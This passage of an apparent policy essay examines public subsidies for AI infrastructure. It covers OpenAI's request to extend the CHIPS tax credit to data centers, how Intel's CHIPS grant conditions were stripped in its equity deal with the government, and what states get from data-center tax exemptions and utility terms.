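Free access is a real benefit that critics of the industry tend to overlook. The labor figure is more ambiguous, because electricians would gain from the demand but anyone building housing or a factory would have to compete to hire them. The growth estimate comes from a company seeking support, and even if it is right, it doesn't show how much of the investment depends on a subsidy.

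Lehane asked the administration to work with Congress to extend the CHIPS investment tax credit, the subsidy with the fewest conditions, to AI servers, AI data centers and grid components. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) gives the rate as 35 percent. OpenAI and its partners had announced more than $400 billion of investment over three years in Stargate, their data-center project. If all of it qualified, the credit would be worth about $140 billion, more than three times what Congress appropriated for CHIPS manufacturing incentives. Some costs would not qualify, so the actual figure would be lower.

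In its letter, OpenAI said that its data centers could cut their electricity use during peak demand, that it would train local workers, and that it aimed to be a "net contributor" to the regions where it builds. None of these commitments is binding. A government that granted the tax credit could write them into law with a penalty for breach, and OpenAI would find it awkward to object to terms it had proposed.

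In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, went further and suggested a federal "backstop". It would "really drop the cost of the financing" and let companies borrow more against each project, according to Revolving Door Project's *Trump's Compute Corruption*. If lenders will cover 70 percent of a $10 billion data center, for example, the owners must put in $3 billion. If a federal guarantee persuades lenders to cover 90 percent, the owners need only $1 billion, and the government takes on much of the risk they shed. The owners still keep the profits if the project succeeds.

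OpenAI soon retreated from the guarantee. Friar said that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", and chief executive Sam Altman denied that OpenAI wanted a bailout. But Altman repeated the request for the tax credit, as *OpenAI's Altman urges U.S. to expand Chips Act tax credit* reported that month.

Senator Elizabeth Warren replied in a letter to the White House, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). She accepted that tax credits and loan guarantees can support critical industries, but asked how taxpayers would share in the benefits of any backstop. Warren overstated OpenAI's request when she wrote that the company sought grants or loan guarantees for its commercial data centers, since Lehane had requested these for manufacturers of products such as transformers and processed metals. Her question about sharing the benefits applies equally to the tax credit, which would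 cover data centers directly.

### Critics who would refuse the subsidy too

Some critics of conditions conclude that if politicians will always attach extra goals to public money, as Bourne's title suggests, the simplest solution is to spend less of it. AI Now partly agrees. It and a free-market critic can both oppose a tax break for a company that would have built anyway, but AI Now would also regulate the company heavily, while the free-market critic would rather leave it alone.

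Opposition on the left has grown as the industry has taken on more debt. The Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* argues that revenue from generative AI would have to grow by orders of magnitude within a few years to repay what companies have borrowed. The Revolving Door Project cites the rating agency Fitch, which in the third quarter of 2026 ranked an AI market correction among the main short-term risks to financial markets.

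Chen offers the main reply from within this camp. The federal government is already shaping the AI industry through land, loans and equity stakes, and Chen would redirect that power toward workers and the public instead of giving it up. A pledge never to rescue AI companies might also fail in practice. If they owed so much that their failure threatened the wider economy, the government might rescue them anyway, in a hurry. Opponents of a bailout therefore have a reason to settle its terms in advance, even if they hope the terms are never used.

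## What chip grants and data-center tax breaks show

Many chipmakers accepted the CHIPS conditions, but the Commerce Department then gave up many of the terms it had negotiated. States attached fewer conditions to their data-center tax breaks, some of which now cost far more than lawmakers expected.

### Did the conditions delay chip factories?

Companies knew the conditions when they applied. The roughly 600 statements of interest they sent took little effort, so the number of full applications is a better measure of demand. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reports 103 applications in *Information on Projects Funded to Strengthen U.S. Supply Chain* (2025). By July 2025, Commerce had funded 40 projects at 19 companies. Nobody has counted the companies that read the notice and didn't apply, so these figures can't show how many projects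 the conditions deterred.

The awards came slowly. Congress passed the CHIPS Act in August 2022, but Commerce signed its first preliminary agreement in December 2023 and announced its first final award in September 2024. It then announced 18 of the 19 companies' awards between November 15, 2024 and January 17, 2025, three days before the administration changed. The approaching deadline evidently did much to speed up the awards.

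Dates published by the Congressional Research Service allow a rough test of whether these conditions slowed awards. The ten companies that won more than $150 million in direct funding, the threshold for childcare plans and profit sharing, waited a median of 187 days between preliminary and final terms. The nine that won less waited a median of 139 days. The conditions might account for up to seven weeks of the wait, but probably account for less, since a multibillion-dollar award needs more scrutiny anyway. The longest wait, 350 days, was for BAE's award of about $36 million, while Hemlock Semiconductor won $325 million and waited only 78 days.

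Companies and local officials mostly blamed other things for late factories:

| Project | Change of schedule | Reasons reported |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, first Arizona factory | Production moved from 2024 to 2025 | Too few workers skilled at installing equipment |
| TSMC, second Arizona factory | At least a year later than the planned 2026 | Uncertainty over CHIPS money, among other reasons |
| Samsung, Texas | Full production moved from 2024 to 2025 | Slow federal funding, according to industry media |
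| Intel, Ohio | Opening moved from 2026 to 2030 | Business needs and market demand |
| Micron, New York | Opening moved from 2028 to late 2030 | Labor and supply shortages; environmental review |

None of the companies in the Congressional Research Service's account blamed childcare, wages or profit sharing. Demand also sped up one project, as TSMC later moved its second factory forward from 2028 to 2027 because customers wanted more AI chips. General law required Micron's environmental review because the company planned to fill more than 200 acres of wetlands.

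The conditions may still have contributed to the "uncertainty over CHIPS money", because Commerce had to judge every plan it asked for. The Congressional Research Service suggests that fewer criteria could speed up reviews but somewhat reduce accountability. But waits did not shorten under an administration that wanted fewer conditions. Twelve companies with preliminary agreements still had no final award in June 2026. One of them, Bosch, received its $225 million by mid-July, about a year and a half after its preliminary agreement.

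Companies mostly kept to their contracts once they had them. GAO's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026) examined 24 milestones that companies other than Intel had completed by April 2026. The companies finished all 24 by the contractual deadlines, but only about half by the earlier dates they had originally expected. They met the deadlines partly because the deadlines were generous. Commerce also let one company finish two projects two years later than agreed so that it could add a third.

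### How Intel's conditions disappeared

In November 2024, Intel signed a contract for up to $7.865 billion toward six projects in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon. It had received about $2.2 billion by August 2025, when President Trump called on its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over ties to China. The administration then asked for a share of the company.

*‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) uses court documents reported by WIRED to describe the pressure on Intel. A Commerce lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The board's minutes recorded the proposed economic terms as unattractive in their current form. Two days later the directors approved the deal.

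The government agreed to pay for its stake in Intel with money it had already promised the company. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a securities filing on the August 22 agreement, the company would receive $8.87 billion. Of this, $5.695 billion was the unpaid part of its CHIPS grant and $3.175 billion came from Secure Enclave, a program for military chips. In return, Intel agreed to issue up to 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 percent of the company. It put 158.7 million of these into escrow, to be released as the Secure Enclave money arrived.

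Five days later the two sides amended the grant contract. The amendment, included in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of August 27, deletes profit sharing, the milestone schedule, the reporting rules and the prevailing-wage annex. Intel still has to follow wage law, but the contract no longer sets out how Commerce will check that it does.

The contract still includes a clawback for unfinished projects, but almost nothing is left for it to cover. Under the amendment, a project is complete once Intel has spent at least $7.865 billion on eligible costs across all its projects. Intel certified that it had already spent that much, and Commerce accepted that all six projects were complete, including the Ohio factory that won't open until 2030. Intel may also move grant money between sites, up to $3 billion per project, so the $1.5 billion meant for Ohio could go to Arizona.

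The worker and community commitments that Congress required were similarly weakened. Breaking them still counts as a default, but only during a "period of performance" that ends when the projects are complete, and under the new definition that period was already over.

Intel remained bound by its security obligations and the ban on spending the grant on buybacks or dividends, and it could still lose some or all of the money for a breach. Congress wrote these limits into the statute, which helps explain why they lasted. But Congress also required the completion clawback and the worker commitments, and Commerce made both ineffective by redefining a word, so a statutory condition also needs a definition of success that the agency can't change.

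By April 2026, Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion under the whole program. Intel had received $7.865 billion of that, or 60 percent, most of it after Commerce removed the milestones.

The deal may not be final. Intel warned investors that a court, Congress or a later administration could find it unauthorized. Richard Paisner, a shareholder, sued the board and the Commerce Department in April 2026, alleging that the directors "caved to the government's extortion". Intel replies that the directors negotiated and won better terms, including immediate payment. The court has scheduled a hearing for December 10. Paisner can sue because he owns part of Intel, an option that workers and neighboring towns lack.

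### What an equity stake can and can't do

The government's stake in Intel has been a very good investment so far. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, valued it at about $61 billion at Intel's record close in June 2026 and about $24 billion on November 6. The lower figure is still 2.75 times the grant money the government exchanged for the shares.

Profit sharing could not have returned that much. Under the notice's 75 percent cap, Intel would have owed at most about $5.9 billion, and probably nothing. GAO found profit-sharing agreements on 27 of the first 40 projects, with a median threshold of $7.7 billion and a median government share of 22 percent. Commerce set the thresholds so far above projected profits that it generally expected no payments. Equity is therefore a better way for the public to share in an AI boom than profit sharing on the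 CHIPS model, provided the government can bear the losses if the shares fall.

But equity doesn't oblige a company to do anything for workers or customers, such as providing childcare or selling universities affordable chips. The government holds its Intel shares passively, with no board seat and no special right to information, and must usually vote as the board recommends. Owning shares may even work against affordable chips, since a shareholder gains when the company can charge more. The Commerce lawyer also told Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. A government that helps a company it partly owns find customers is poorly placed to ensure equal treatment for that company's rivals.

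One part of the deal does work like a condition. If Intel's ownership of its chipmaking business falls below 51 percent within five years, the government may buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. At the November 6 price of $56.28, that would transfer roughly $8.7 billion from the other shareholders, ignoring the new shares' effect on the price. This gives Intel a strong reason to keep its factories. In principle, a government could write similar warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price) that take effect when a company breaks a promise about access or wages.

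### Changes to the other awards

Intel's amendment was the largest, but GAO counted 14 companies that amended their awards between January 2025 and April 2026. Nine changed their workforce terms, removing childcare requirements and giving companies more freedom over how to spend training money. Most profit-sharing agreements remained in place, though Commerce removed them from two projects and revised the terms for a third. A second company gave the government a warrant to buy its shares.

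Commerce increasingly asks for equity up front. USA Rare Earth won a $277 million grant in 2026 and gave the government shares of the same value. It also gave warrants worth about $302 million in exchange for a $1.3 billion loan. Three research awards totaling $900 million also included equity, as did $874 million in preliminary awards for the compute supply chain that Commerce announced in July. Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026) reported final research awards to four firms in October, and NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq* (2026) announced up to $38 million for Diraq in November.

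AI Now was right that the conditions on CHIPS grants could disappear during implementation. Adding more conditions to the contract would not have helped much, because the problem was the government's willingness to enforce them. Automatic penalties and a right for outsiders to sue would have made the conditions harder to abandon.

### What states get for data-center tax breaks

Forty states subsidize data centers, usually by exempting their equipment from sales tax, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. Good Jobs First estimated that ten states together gave up about $3.1 billion a year, Bloomberg Government reported in April 2025 in *State Losses From Data Center Tax Breaks Top $3 Billion Annually*. A year later, Good Jobs First found that Georgia, Virginia and Texas each reported losing at least $1 billion a year, while 14 states disclosed nothing (Hardy, 2026, *Many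 states don’t report losses from data center tax breaks, study says*).

These costs are hard to control because any qualifying company can claim the exemption. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of Illinois projects with an exemption rose from six in 2020 to 27 by 2024. Georgia raised its cost estimate for fiscal 2026 by 664 percent, to $2.5 billion, according to Good Jobs First figures published by AutoInformed, which implies an earlier estimate of about $330 million. When a program costs this much more than the legislature expected when approving it, the legislature has not really decided to spend the money.

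National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026) argues that none of this should be called a loss, because states almost always exempt business equipment from sales tax and data centers merely get ordinary treatment. The argument is reasonable where every business gets the same exemption. It is weaker in Virginia, where a data center generally has to bring in at least $150 million of investment to qualify, so a small firm can pay tax on a server that Amazon buys tax-free.

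Data centers create few permanent jobs. Virginia's legislative auditor, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, reported in 2024 that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center employs about 50 people full-time, roughly half of them contractors. Construction can employ about 1,500 at its peak, but only for a year or two. But PwC, in a 2025 study for the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, attributed 4.7 million American jobs in 2023 to the industry. That total includes jobs at suppliers and jobs that depend on workers' spending. It also covers all data centers, whether or not a subsidy influenced them, so it doesn't show how many jobs a state's tax break created.

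To judge a data-center tax exemption, a state needs to know what share of projects would have gone elsewhere without it. In 2018, Timothy Bartik, an economist at the Upjohn Institute, reviewed 30 studies of state and local incentives and concluded that they typically change between 2 and 25 percent of the decisions they reward. But in 2019, Virginia's auditor estimated that 90 percent of the subsidized data-center investment would not have come to the state without its exemption.

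If each exemption costs $100 million and exemptions change one decision in ten, the state pays $1 billion for every data center it gains. If they change nine in ten, it pays about $111 million.

Both estimates could be right. Bartik's range covers many industries, and sales tax matters more for data centers than for most of them because servers are a large part of a data center's cost and owners replace them every few years. But Virginia's figure includes data centers that would have gone to another state without the exemption. An exemption can win a project for Virginia and add almost nothing to the national total, which is a good argument for a federal limit on this kind of competition between states. Bloomberg Government's *Backlash Spurs Review of Data Center Tax Breaks* (2026) notes that opponents of the exemptions see signs that substantial construction would continue without them.

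### Can states enforce conditions?

Virginia attaches conditions to its exemption. Besides making the minimum investment, a company must usually create 50 jobs that pay at least one and a half times the local average wage. Since a large data center needs about that many people anyway, the job requirement probably changes little. The public also can't easily check whether companies meet it. The Center Square's *Virginia Data Center Deals Lack Transparency, Watchdog Says* (2025) reports that the state does not publish which companies receive the exemption or how much each one saves. In 2026, legislators ended their regular session without a budget because they could not agree on the exemption's future.

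Ohio's governor instead imposed a moratorium on the state's exemption. This protects revenue without requiring the state to monitor anyone, but the state gets no promises about jobs or wages from companies that build anyway.

Ohio also put conditions on electricity, which developers find harder to do without. In July 2025, the state's utility regulator approved new terms for large data centers served by the power company AEP Ohio. The data centers must pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. They must also show that they can afford it and pay a fee if they leave early. Requests for power fell afterward from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Many of the projects that dropped out were probably speculative, though some may have been serious and moved to another state.

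The Ohio rule is easier to enforce than a jobs promise because the utility already meters the electricity and sends the bill, so it needs no inspectors. Terms of service like these look better than subsidy conditions for protecting households from data-center costs. They don't help with wages or access to compute, which have little to do with the cost of a power line.

By March 2026, more than a dozen states were curtailing or rewriting their data-center tax exemptions. Minnesota has a law that would be useful in any state that keeps its exemption. It requires an estimate of lost revenue and a statement of what the tax break is for, without which nobody can judge whether a company has delivered what was intended. The Minnesota Legislative Budget Office commissioned an evaluation of the state's data-center exemption under this law.

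### Access and price remain almost untested

No CHIPS award or state tax break described here requires a cloud company to serve rivals on equal terms or reserve affordable compute for researchers. There is therefore no record of whether companies would accept such a duty, what it would cost them, or whether small users would benefit.

The National Semiconductor Technology Center could have provided some evidence. Congress ordered the Commerce Department to create it for shared chip research, and paying members were to share its facilities and equipment. About 200 companies and universities had joined by the time Commerce canceled the center's $7.4 billion award in August 2025, arguing that the nonprofit running it had been set up illegally. Commerce now plans to run the center itself, but GAO found no detailed plan for meeting the law's requirements.

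The closest working example comes from the military. GAO reports that some chip companies promised the Defense Department priority access to critical technologies. One company already charged the department its cost per unit plus a fixed markup, and Commerce used the grant negotiations to make sure that savings from the new investment would lower that price. For example, with a 10 percent markup, the department would pay $110 for a chip that costs $100 to make, and $88 if the new factory cut the cost to $80. Both departments plan to audit the company's costs.

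So the government has negotiated over access and price when it was the customer. Extending this to cloud computing would be harder, because a regulator would have to decide how much of a shared data center's cost belongs to each user and check that the company doesn't give outsiders slower service. A state could try it on a small scale by requiring one subsidized data center to sell a fixed share of its computing time to universities and small firms at a published price. The state could then report who used it and how long they waited.
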